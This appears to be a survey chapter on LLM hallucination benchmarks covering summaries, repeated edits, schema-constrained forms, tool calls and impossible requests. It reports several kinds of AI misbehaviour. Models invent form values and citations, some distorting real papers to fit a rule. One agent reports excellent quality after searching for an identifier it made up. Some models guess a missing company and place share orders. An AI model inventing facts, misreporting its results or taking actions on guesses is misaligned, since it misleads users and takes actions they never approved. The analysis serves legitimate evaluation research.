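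A model's conclusions from the article are harder to classify than outside facts. Suppose an article lists a company's revenue as $40 million one year and $50 million the next, and the model writes in its summary that revenue rose by a quarter. Si and colleagues call a claim faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document, so they would count this one as faithful. Under Bao and colleagues' definitions, an annotator might accept it or mark it as a benign hallucination, because that label covers additions supported by logical reasoning. Vectara instructs the model in its prompt not to infer anything, so the claim breaks an instruction even though the article supports it.

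### Judge models and FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark also tests whether responses stick to a long document, but it uses judge models instead of a trained classifier. Tamber and colleagues list its original judges as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using judges from three companies should reduce the effect of any one model favouring its own answers.

The early scores were close together. Lenz, a website that checks claims, lists accuracies of 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 82.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 80.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first figure had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the benchmark could not reliably separate the top two. These models are now old, and Google has since included grounding in a wider set of factuality tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model also leads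 that ranking.

Favouritism may be a smaller problem than differences in strictness. Tamber and colleagues had three judge models, each using the FaithJudge method, score the same 511 responses from each of three models. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Responses by | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
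| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

Neither Gemini nor o3-mini ranked itself first. Llama 4 Maverick came last with all three judges, so the order of the models was fairly stable. But o3-mini's rate would be 5.7% with Gemini as the judge and 18.4% with Llama, so rates from benchmarks with different judges can't be compared directly, even if they define "hallucination" the same way.

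### Why reasoning models had higher rates

Models that think before they answer are worse at sticking to a text, possibly because their summaries are longer. Suppose each claim in a summary has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsupported, and the detector flags any summary with at least one unsupported claim. It would flag 4.9% of summaries with 10 claims and 14.0% of those with 30. Two models writing summaries of these lengths would have the same error rate per claim, but their flag rates would differ by about as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and Gemini 3 Pro's do. The prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, which leaves room for such differences, since a summary of a 10,000-word article can run to 2,000 words. Vectara records the average length of each model's summaries but doesn't adjust the rates for it.

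Another possibility is that reasoning models draw more conclusions. Developers train them to work out what follows from the information they have, but the prompt instructs them not to. A model that copies sentences from the article runs almost no risk of hallucinating, and Tamber and colleagues note that copying the whole article would technically avoid hallucinations altogether. A model that connects facts from different parts of the article may write a better summary and still get a worse score. Vectara similarly suggested that DeepSeek R1 might be "overhelping", or adding information the reader might want, but doubted that reasoning was the main cause of its high hallucination rate.

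HHEM may flag more hallucinations in reasoning models than a human reader would. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which gives later results from FaithJudge, lists lower hallucination rates for two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and an updated version of DeepSeek R1 (9.8%), than for two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o (15.9%) and Llama 3.3 70B (16.4%). That looks like the reverse of Vectara's result.

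The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because FaithJudge's rate also covers question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The full results from Tamber and colleagues, for an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, include figures for summaries alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 32 of 222 summaries, about the same as the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't reason and was wrong in 31. GPT-4o was wrong in 44. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash came from the business descriptions, where it made 6 errors in 150 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 20. On this evidence, reasoning models are no worse at summarising, and they may be better at some other tasks that use a source. However, the judge, o3-mini, is itself a reasoning model and might tend to agree with them about what a document supports.

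Detector bias can't fully explain DeepSeek R1's higher hallucination rate. R1 was built from an earlier model, V3, so comparing the two is more informative than comparing unrelated models. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports that R1's rate was about four times V3's when measured with HHEM, and that judge models using the FACTS method showed the same trend. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a slightly higher rate than GPT-4o when measured with HHEM, but not with the FACTS method.

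If reasoning always reduced faithfulness, the increase should appear in both pairs. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reported in February 2025 that the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest hallucination rates in Vectara's tests. A Vectara employee told Semafor that R1's problem came from how DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model, not from reasoning alone. That explanation fits the evidence better than blaming reasoning in general, although outsiders can't easily check which part of DeepSeek's training was responsible.

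Reasoning can help a model recognise unsupported claims. In the tests by Si and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 76.8 as a detector with reasoning off and 84.4 with it on. If the same holds when a model reads its own drafts, a reasoning model that adds "South Korean" may well be able to tell that the phrase isn't in the article. The leaderboard's launch results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and other ways. The best test would be to run the leaderboard on one model with reasoning on and off, hold summary length constant, and have people check a sample of the flagged summaries.

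### Errors that build up over repeated edits

Readers can check a summary against the original, but an edited document usually replaces the original. A wrong figure in a paragraph that nobody asked the model to change may therefore go unnoticed. Unless the model has tools for changing one passage at a time, it writes out the whole file again, and it can introduce an error in any line that should stay the same.

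Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage models do to documents they edit, without writing a correct answer for every edit. They paired each instruction with one that reverses it. In one example, a model must split the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merge them back into one file in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original accounts. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits, and compared the result with the original after each round trip.

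Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from Python code to music notation and recipes, using real documents of a few thousand tokens. Each field has its own scoring program. The recipe program weights ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. The researchers wrote these programs because general measures of similarity did badly. Even scores from GPT-5.4 as a judge model agreed only moderately with the specialised scores.

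The best models of early 2026 did well on a single round trip and much worse on ten. The scores below are averages across all fields, and a score of 100 means the document came back intact. The prediction for 20 edits assumes that every round trip preserves the same proportion as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Observed after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
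| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |

These three models lost an average of 25% of the score, and all 19 models tested lost an average of 50%. The damage built up more slowly than predicted, probably partly because the scores are averaged across documents that a model handles well, which stay nearly intact, and others that deteriorate quickly. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and there may have been less left to damage.

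Results depended heavily on the type of document. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats such as earnings statements and music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues describe the typical errors as few but severe.

Four models were also tested with tools that let them read and write files or run code, and they scored an average of six points lower with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools added a lot of text for the models to keep track of, and the models often rewrote whole files instead of changing them with code. GPT-5.4 used code more than the older GPT-4.1, and its score fell less. The researchers used a basic set-up, so a commercial editing agent might do better.

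The 25% figure is a loss on a weighted score, not the share of words that are wrong. It combines missing passages, altered facts and additions, so it isn't a rate of invented content either. Any difference that remains after a round trip is a change that the two instructions, taken together, didn't ask for. But the score doesn't distinguish between a payment that was deleted from the Hack Club accounts, one that was changed from $45 to $54 and one that was invented.

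The method can also miss mistakes. If a model files a food payment under travel when it splits the accounts, merging the files puts the payment back in its place by date, and the accounts look correct again. Someone who asked only for the split would be left with the error.

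## Questions and forms the document cannot answer

A model writing a summary can leave out anything the article doesn't cover, but a model answering a question or filling in a form is prompted for a particular item even when the document doesn't contain it. Many companies use models to turn documents into database records, so a guess can end up unmarked in a column of real values.

### How a form restricts the answer

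Developers usually describe a form with a *schema*, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of entry each one accepts. The output is normally in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. Some fields accept any text, while others accept only one value from a closed list. Suppose a company gives a model its support tickets and this form, in which every field is required:

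| Field | Permitted entry | Is there room to say that the information is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated" | No |
| Main complaints | A list with at least one text item | Yes, awkwardly |
| Representative quote | Any text | Yes |

One ticket gives the customer's plan and the length of the call, and notes that nobody transcribed the call. The model can write "no quote available" in the form's last field, but the first field accepts only values from a closed list, and the ticket supports none of them. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the list would let the model fill in that field without inventing an answer.

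If the schema is only part of the prompt, the model can still reply in prose that it can't fill in the form. *Constrained decoding* prevents this. Software converts the schema into a grammar and, at each step, blocks every token that would break it. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(x) is the model's original probability for token x, the new probability is:

p′(x) = p(x) / (sum of p(y) over all y in A), for x in A, and 0 for every other token

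Suppose that when a model reaches the sentiment field, it assigns 97% probability to starting an explanation that there is no transcript, 2% to "frustrated", 0.8% to "neutral" and 0.2% to "satisfied". The grammar blocks the explanation, so the probability of "frustrated" rises to 67%. The database then records a frustrated customer, but not the 97% probability the model had assigned to the explanation.

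OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to the company's version of this feature, states that developers must mark every field as required but can let a field accept null, JSON's empty value. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can produce hallucinations (a term the guide leaves undefined) when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence then.

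Some specifications require the model to enter a filler value. The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes default rules for required fields that the model can't fill from the image. The usual default for text is "#", which is easy to spot, but when a closed list has no stated default, the model must enter the first permitted value, which looks just like a real entry.

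### The PhantomFill experiment

*PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) tested how much the answer format matters. Thirteen models received the same social-media posts and the same question about how people were reacting. The posts included engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text, so Usman counted any concrete claim about what people were saying or feeling as invented.

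The models answered in three formats: two to four sentences of prose, a JSON form in which every field accepted an escape value ("insufficient evidence" or null), and a form with required fields and no escape value. The required fields included sentiment, chosen from a closed list, and a list of themes with a minimum length. A program scored the forms and a judge model scored the prose. The table shows how often the four leading commercial models invented content. Each cell covers 40 trials, except for Opus 4.8's two forms, which had 53 each.

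| Model | Free text | Form with escape values | Form with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused all 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |

Format affected GPT-5.5 most clearly. It invented something in 1 of 40 prose trials, but in every trial with required fields. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The comparison between its two forms is especially convincing because the same program scored both, and they differed mainly in whether an escape value was available. With 40 trials each, the 95% confidence intervals for the two forms are 0–9% and 91–100%.

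Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits GPT-5.5 but not most of the other models. Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions in 98% of its prose answers, before it had seen any form. The nine open models, which had up to 26 billion parameters, did so in 65% to 100% of theirs, so the 100% rate with the required form was often little or no increase. Haiku 4.5 invented reactions in over half its prose answers but refused every required form and explained why it couldn't fill it in honestly. Perhaps a form with no honest entry makes the missing evidence more obvious, although the experiment can't confirm this.

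The definition of invention is also strict. A reader could argue that 12,400 likes are weak evidence of a positive reaction, which would make "positive" a poor inference rather than an invention. A list of themes from replies that nobody supplied is harder to defend.

### Whether models use an escape value

GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every trial and Opus 4.8 in 91%, but Haiku 4.5 used them in only 42% and Sonnet 4.6 in 10%. Of the nine open models, eight invented reactions in at least 92% of trials. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 invented them in 60% of trials with escape values and 88% in prose, so Usman's claim that all nine ignored the option is slightly overstated. Adding an escape value takes little work, but developers need to check that their model will use it.

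Usman then repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They invented content in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In 200 trials, the models never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or a representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for the level of controversy. A typical output contained "positive" for sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction, followed by "insufficient evidence" for controversy.

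Usman's interpretation is that the models don't use the escape value when it would replace an answer. Twelve cases are weak evidence for this, especially since nine came from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The test does show that offering an honest entry is not enough to stop these models from inventing content. But it reveals little about how constrained decoding affects a careful model, since all five had already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers. Testing Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 would be more informative, because constrained decoding would block the prose refusals that kept their rates low.

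*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of an escape value. Models read a report of a hospital incident, along with Minnesota's reporting rules, and classify the incident as "Reportable", "Non-Reportable" or "Uncertain". In 257 of the 5,074 cases, the rules are silent or contradictory, so the right answer is "Uncertain". *PSEBench* scores performance on these cases with F1, which combines the share of uncertain cases that a model catches with the share of its "Uncertain" answers that are right.

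GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.0, Claude Opus 4.7 57.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 49.2. The older GPT-5 scored 12.8, yet it classified 90.2% of all cases correctly. Only about 5% of the cases were uncertain, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem. GPT-5 did much better at recognising when a report lacked facts and asking for them, with an F1 of 77.7. A model that notices missing facts may therefore still overlook an unclear rule. Han and colleagues generated the uncertain cases from 11 patterns, so the cases are less varied than their number suggests.

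### Which fields models fill with inventions

PhantomFill's second set of inputs was 20 support tickets with details such as priority and number of previous contacts, but no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it answered in prose or had escape values, but it invented something in all 20 required forms. It always filled in the closed list for sentiment, for example with "frustrated" for a high-priority customer who had been in touch three times before. It invented complaints in three forms but never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" instead. The claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard" doesn't match this count. Required closed lists with no escape value are therefore a good place for developers to start looking for the riskiest parts of their forms.

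The three Claude models did much better on tickets than on social-media posts, and on tickets they invented nothing in any format. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 required forms, while Opus 4.8 returned JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the ticket included a transcript, all three and GPT-5.5 filled in every form correctly, so the models weren't simply being cautious.

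Sonnet 4.6 therefore invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of required forms but never invented a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing one person's words as worse than describing a crowd. Usman also points out that the ticket form asks for an exact quote, which makes the invention more blatant. Another possible reason is that the ticket includes a note that the call wasn't transcribed, whereas the model has to notice for itself that the replies to the posts are missing. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

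### When an instruction conflicts with the form

Usman also tried telling models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this cut invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the open models, which still invented content every time. Opus 4.8 avoided inventing content with or without the instruction. The invention rate for Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field.

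The form didn't permit null, so a model could not satisfy both the schema and the instruction. Phi-4 followed the instruction and GPT-5.5 followed the schema. Each model had only ten trials in this test, which is enough to distinguish 100% from 0% but too few to rule out a small effect of the instruction.

Refusing can also cause failures, because software that expects JSON will usually break when it receives a paragraph of prose, even an honest one. A developer who sees only the errors may well switch to a model that always completes the form. Among the combinations in the social-media test, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented content and broken formats. Opus 4.8's improvised JSON is a reasonable compromise, since a program can read the reason for the refusal even though the fields it needs are missing.

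PhantomFill is a small study by one independent researcher, using synthetic inputs in English only. Usman reached the commercial models through the companies' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these would make the measured effect smaller, but they could also make it larger by encouraging a model to finish the task. GPT-5.5's jump from 0% to 100% is far too large to be chance, but it needs replication with direct access to the model and more kinds of form.

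### Questions about facts missing from a long text

Eliav got a very different result from questions in prose. The second experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale* used the same five models as the test of 10 to 160 rules. The models read between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the "Book of Veyra", a program-generated encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so they could not know the answers from training. Some questions asked for a fact in the text, and others asked for a fact the text did not contain. A third kind stated a false premise, such as a wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was correct.

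The models invented nothing in 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts. These answers came from about 120 distinct questions, which Eliav put to several models, three times each, with the text in four layouts, so they are weaker evidence of a near-zero rate than 5,760 independent answers would be. With independent answers, the true rate of invention would very probably be below about 0.05% (3 divided by 5,760).

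A model could also score zero by declining every question. On the false-premise questions, which the text did answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none at 2,000 tokens but 90% at 128,000, the longest text it received. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% to 79% at 512,000 tokens. The other three models never refused more than about 36%. Near their limits, the two Claude models may have invented nothing because they were generally reluctant to answer. Reluctance can't explain the results for short texts, where all five models answered nearly every question about stated facts correctly and still invented nothing.

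Both studies tested Haiku 4.5, and its results help explain how the two sets of findings can both be true. When answering in prose, it invented reactions to 55% of Usman's posts but none of the facts missing from Eliav's text. The answers were in prose in both cases, so their format can't explain the difference, but the questions might. A post's like count gives a clue to the reactions, and a description of a crowd can be vague, whereas the Book of Veyra gives no clue to an unstated fact about a made-up guild. GPT-5.5's results show a separate effect of answer format, which Eliav didn't test because the four layouts applied only to the supplied text.

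Other models do invent facts when asked direct questions. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 open-weight models about things that appeared nowhere in a set of generated documents, and about details missing from particular documents. The lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19% with 32,000 tokens of documents. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model tested had a rate above 10%.

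Roig also found that models that are good at finding facts may still invent answers when the facts are missing. With 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B both had an overall accuracy of around 90%, within about three percentage points of each other. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% to 6% of the questions about missing information, while Qwen3 235B did so for 20% to 23%. Most of Roig's models are older than Eliav's, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Eliav's zero comes from five recent models and one fictional text, so it may not hold for models in general.

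### Omission and invention in wide forms

An ordinary accuracy score counts a field as wrong whether the model overlooked a value or made one up. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by distinguishing fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly null, and fields that are missing from the output. It counts an omission if the human annotators recorded a borrower's name and the model leaves out the field, and a hallucination if they recorded null and the model supplies a name. A company may prefer the omission, because a blank is easier to notice than a false name.

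The benchmark has 35 PDF documents and five forms, with 12 to 369 fields each. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from late 2025. None of the 42 attempts at the widest form, for company financial reports, produced valid JSON, so there was no usable output to check for invented content. Across all the forms, the most common failures were empty responses and stray commas.

Switching on the providers' constrained decoding, which should prevent stray commas, reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers accept only some schemas. Every provider rejected the schema for the résumé form, which models had completed validly in 26 of 42 attempts when the schema was just part of the prompt.

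Ferguson and colleagues don't report how often models filled in fields that should have been null. In the valid outputs, 73% of fields were correct, but the other 27% includes omissions, misreadings and inventions. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that matched the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong, but these error rates don't show how many of the wrong values were made up.

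Models can be very accurate when a form's values are in the document. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of 1,777 US government forms filled with synthetic data, typically with 11 fields to extract. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied 98.0% of the values exactly, and GPT-4o copied 94.8%. Both are old models, so trouble with reading or filling in forms is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's 100% invention rate on PhantomFill's short forms.

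### Invented arguments in tool calls

To use a tool, such as a database search, a model also fills in a form, naming the tool and supplying *arguments*, such as the customer number to look up. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software, defines "parameter hallucination" as asserting IDs, names, timestamps or URLs that come from neither the user nor the earlier steps.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes how such an error can pass unnoticed. An agent running on the open model Qwen3-32B had to report on a factory's bonding station. It searched the database for "BOND-1", a plausible identifier it had made up, and got no results. The agent concluded that there had been no failures and reported excellent quality, but the station had the line's highest rate of quality problems that week. In a controlled test of 72 calls in which the tools accepted any text, the model made up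 43% of the identifiers.

A closed list of the factory's real identifiers would have ruled out "BOND-1". A closed list makes a model invent a sentiment when no entry is true, but it can prevent an invented identifier when the correct one is listed. It still needs an escape value for a station that isn't on the list.

When a coding agent makes a tool call based on a false assumption about the computer it is working on, it often gets an error message. *StateMirror* (2026) examines 9,595 of these calls, which it terms hallucinated tool calls. More than 85% involved files or Python names, such as a file that didn't exist. When agents recovered, they typically used three steps and 22,400 tokens before trying again with correct information. In 30% of cases they never retried.

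If the missing value is something only the user knows, the agent should ask. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, used 223 pairs of requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited test of tool use, to measure how often models do this. In each pair, one request is complete and the other lacks either a value or a tool that the model needs. In one incomplete request, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and some models guessed Apple and placed the order.

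The seven models tried to take an action with real effects, such as placing an order or changing a file, in 22% to 48% of the incomplete cases. Not all of these attempts involved invented arguments. About half the cases lacked a tool rather than a value, and models sometimes found another way to do the job or did a part of the request that didn't depend on what was missing. On 184 requests that lacked a value rather than a tool, GPT-5.4 tried such an action 11.4% of the time.

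The leaderboard's scoring program skips the turn on which the model should ask for the missing value, so a model gets no credit for asking and no immediate penalty for guessing. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, its rate of attempts on requests with a missing value doubled to 22.8%. Its official score in that category still rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, mostly because it was more persistent on later turns. They told Gemma 4 31B to ask before acting if anything was missing, and its rate of such attempts fell from 21.7% to 12.0%. Gemma was free to reply with a question, unlike GPT-5.5 with PhantomFill's required form. Its official score in the category rose by only half a point.

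## Requests that cannot be met as written

A null option on a form lets a model report honestly that a document lacks the answer. Some requests are harder to fix because what the user wants doesn't exist anywhere. A user might ask for ten famous journal articles on a topic that has only a few, or for a program that a mathematical proof has shown to be impossible. No truthful or working output can meet such an *unsatisfiable request*.

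### Journal articles in a field of conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences or as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) used this to set models a difficult task, asking for ten "famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on each of 25 topics where conference papers dominate, such as diffusion models and speculative decoding. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered from memory, with and without reasoning, although Gemini's reasoning can only be set to a minimum, not switched off. Each model produced 250 records in each mode, and twenty students looked up the titles in Google Scholar.

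Niimi sorts the errors into three classes. A constraint violation is a real paper openly listed as a conference paper or preprint. A distortion is a real paper with its details altered so that it looks like a journal article. A fabrication is a paper that doesn't exist.

| Share of records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
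|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| *of which conference papers* | 64.0% | 11.6% | 57.6% | 24.0% |
| *of which preprints* | 10.8% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| *of which conference papers* | 2.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| *of which preprints* | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
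| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The last row is simply what remains after subtracting the three classes. (For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, Niimi prints a fabrication rate of 8.8% in one place, but the count of 20 records out of 250 gives 8.0%.)

### Why distortions are hard to catch

In one distorted record, a reasoning model gave the right authors, title and year for the paper on Autoformer, a forecasting method, but placed it in a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with a made-up volume, issue and page range. The paper was presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Someone who searches for the title will find a real paper by those authors and may not check the other details, whereas a search for a fabricated title would find no matching paper. Niimi gives a higher-stakes legal example, in which a model asked for binding precedent might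 present a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision.

Of the 57 fabrications that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were supposed survey papers and 19 cited IEEE journals. A title like "a review and outlook" fits almost any topic, and a large journal with a broad scope could plausibly have published such a paper. Fabrications can also contain real parts. The term "distortion" applies only if the citation is based on an identifiable paper, and *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes a less clear case, in which GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent marketing paper whose authors, journal and title all resembled genuine ones.

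Because models tend to memorise highly cited papers accurately, Niimi infers that they had memorised the correct venue for Autoformer and changed it to satisfy the rule. That is plausible, and the increase in distortion came almost entirely from conference papers, as expected if the journal rule caused it. But the study didn't examine the models' written reasoning, so it can't distinguish a deliberate alteration from a recall error.

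### Did reasoning make the lists worse?

Niimi concludes that reasoning models "trade honest constraint violations for detection-resistant distortions", and calls this a fundamental limitation of reasoning. The results give some support to the first claim. Distortions and fabrications together made up 12.8% of each model's records without reasoning, and rose to 21.6% for GPT-5.2 and 24.8% for Gemini with reasoning.

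However, false records replaced only a minority of the violations that disappeared. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's lists had 154 fewer violations, 22 more distortions or fabrications, and 132 more records with none of these errors. For Gemini the figures were 100, 30 and 70. Reasoning apparently helped mainly by leading the models to real journal articles, so the request was often difficult rather than impossible.

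If a user discards every record labelled as a conference paper or preprint, 63 of GPT-5.2's records remain without reasoning, and about half of those are distorted or fabricated. With reasoning, 217 remain, and a quarter are distorted or fabricated. Gemini's share of distorted or fabricated records falls slightly with reasoning, from 38% to 34%. Reasoning gives the user more false records in total, but each apparent journal article is more likely to be accurate, slightly for Gemini and much more for GPT-5.2.

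The study also scored each record's authenticity, ignoring the journal rule. A nonexistent paper scored 0, a real paper with some wrong details scored 1, and a real paper with accurate details scored 2.

| Number of records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Score 1 | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
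| Score 2 | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |
| Average score | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.37 |

On average, reasoning made GPT-5.2's records more authentic and Gemini's less authentic, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a fundamental limitation. The scores also weaken the claim that models without reasoning "maintain factual accuracy". Without reasoning, more than 90% of the models' records named real papers, but only 56% of GPT-5.2's records and 63% of Gemini's had accurate details.

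Some of the differences are also small. GPT-5.2's fabrications rose by seven records, which could easily be chance. The significance tests treat all 250 records as independent observations, although they came from only 25 lists, and one bad list can contain several bad records.

### A prompt that ruled out "I don't know"

The prompt probably matters as much as the reasoning mode. It required a JSON array with "no additional explanation" and specified that "All fields must be filled in", including the journal, volume, issue and pages. A model that could identify only six suitable articles on speculative decoding had no permitted way to indicate this. It could return a short list, which would break the request for ten, or invent four more records. Usman created much the same problem with required fields and no escape value.

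The form gave models one limited way to express doubt, a confidence score from 0 to 100 that each paper "exists exactly as described". A model could have filled in a doubtful record and given it a low score, but Niimi reports no results for this field. The published rates count an invented article with a confidence of 5 the same as one with a confidence of 95, although the first is a much smaller problem.

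Niimi deliberately ruled out "I don't know" as an answer and recommends that real systems allow it, but never tested a prompt that did. The results therefore apply only to how these two models behave when they aren't allowed to say they don't know. Running the same 25 topics with a permitted entry such as "no further articles known" would show whether reasoning models still distort papers when they have that option.

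Models that don't reason before answering can also invent content instead of openly breaking an instruction. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four older models for references on 144 questions, with and without a required range of publication years. GPT-4o, one such model, broke the date rule in only 0.1% of its citations. But the share of its citations that a program could match to a real work fell from 23.5% to 1.9% when the date rule was added. Claude Sonnet's share fell from 38.1% to 11.9%.

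Part of that drop occurred because every date range ended in 2025 and the models had little information about recent papers. The program also left many citations unresolved, so the true shares are uncertain. Still, GPT-4o followed the date rule almost perfectly, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning usually broke the journal rule. Perhaps a range of years is hard to misread, whereas a model may treat a famous conference paper as close enough to a "journal article".

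### Telling a bug from a hallucination

Requests for software offer a cleaner test, since a mathematical proof or a package registry can establish that a request is impossible. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish a *code error*, which is a mistake in a program that otherwise relies on real things, from a *code hallucination*, which introduces something that doesn't exist or a claim that can't be true.

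One way to tell hallucinations from ordinary errors in code is to ask whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without replacing what it relies on. A sorting program that stops one item too early contains an ordinary error, because the sorting method is real and the debugger only has to correct a boundary. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because that module does not exist and the debugger would have to build the program on something else.

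One borderline case is a call to a real function that is unsuited to the job. Dasu and colleagues count this as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't do. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because both can cause tests to fail. Some hallucinations also pass tests. In the study, 43% of hallucinated responses contained code that could compile and run, and were wrong only in a comment, a function's name or the explanation.

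### The impossible requests

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests by hand, each with a note explaining the problem. The requests cover six programming languages and 24 types in three families.

| Family | Types of request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities (8 types) | Impossible speed or approximation claims; fictional algorithms; contradictory constraints; impossible hardware assumptions; impossible distributed systems; security myths; overclaims about formal verification; impossible machine learning | Count the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory |
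| Plausible nonexistent entities (12 types) | Python, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java packages or modules; C headers; standard-library symbols; build flags; protocols; language features; software versions; system integrations | Add routing to a web app with the JavaScript package `express-fastrouter` |
| Typos, transplants and open tasks (4 types) | Misspelled package names; packages requested in the wrong language; classic problems with a twist; open tasks with no false name in them | Find the largest sum of a run of numbers, but only for runs of even length |

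Some of these requests can never be met, such as one for a program that decides whether any other program will ever stop. A request that relies on a nonexistent package, such as `express-fastrouter`, could become possible if someone published a package with that name.

The benchmark also has 91 solvable controls, each a small edit of an impossible request. For example, one replaces a nonexistent Rust package with a real one that does the same job. The controls help identify models that would otherwise score well by refusing everything.

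In the third family, a model can correct a misspelled package name or solve the even-length problem, and the benchmark counts either as correct. Dasu and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to call all 270 requests unsatisfiable.

### Four responses to a contradictory request

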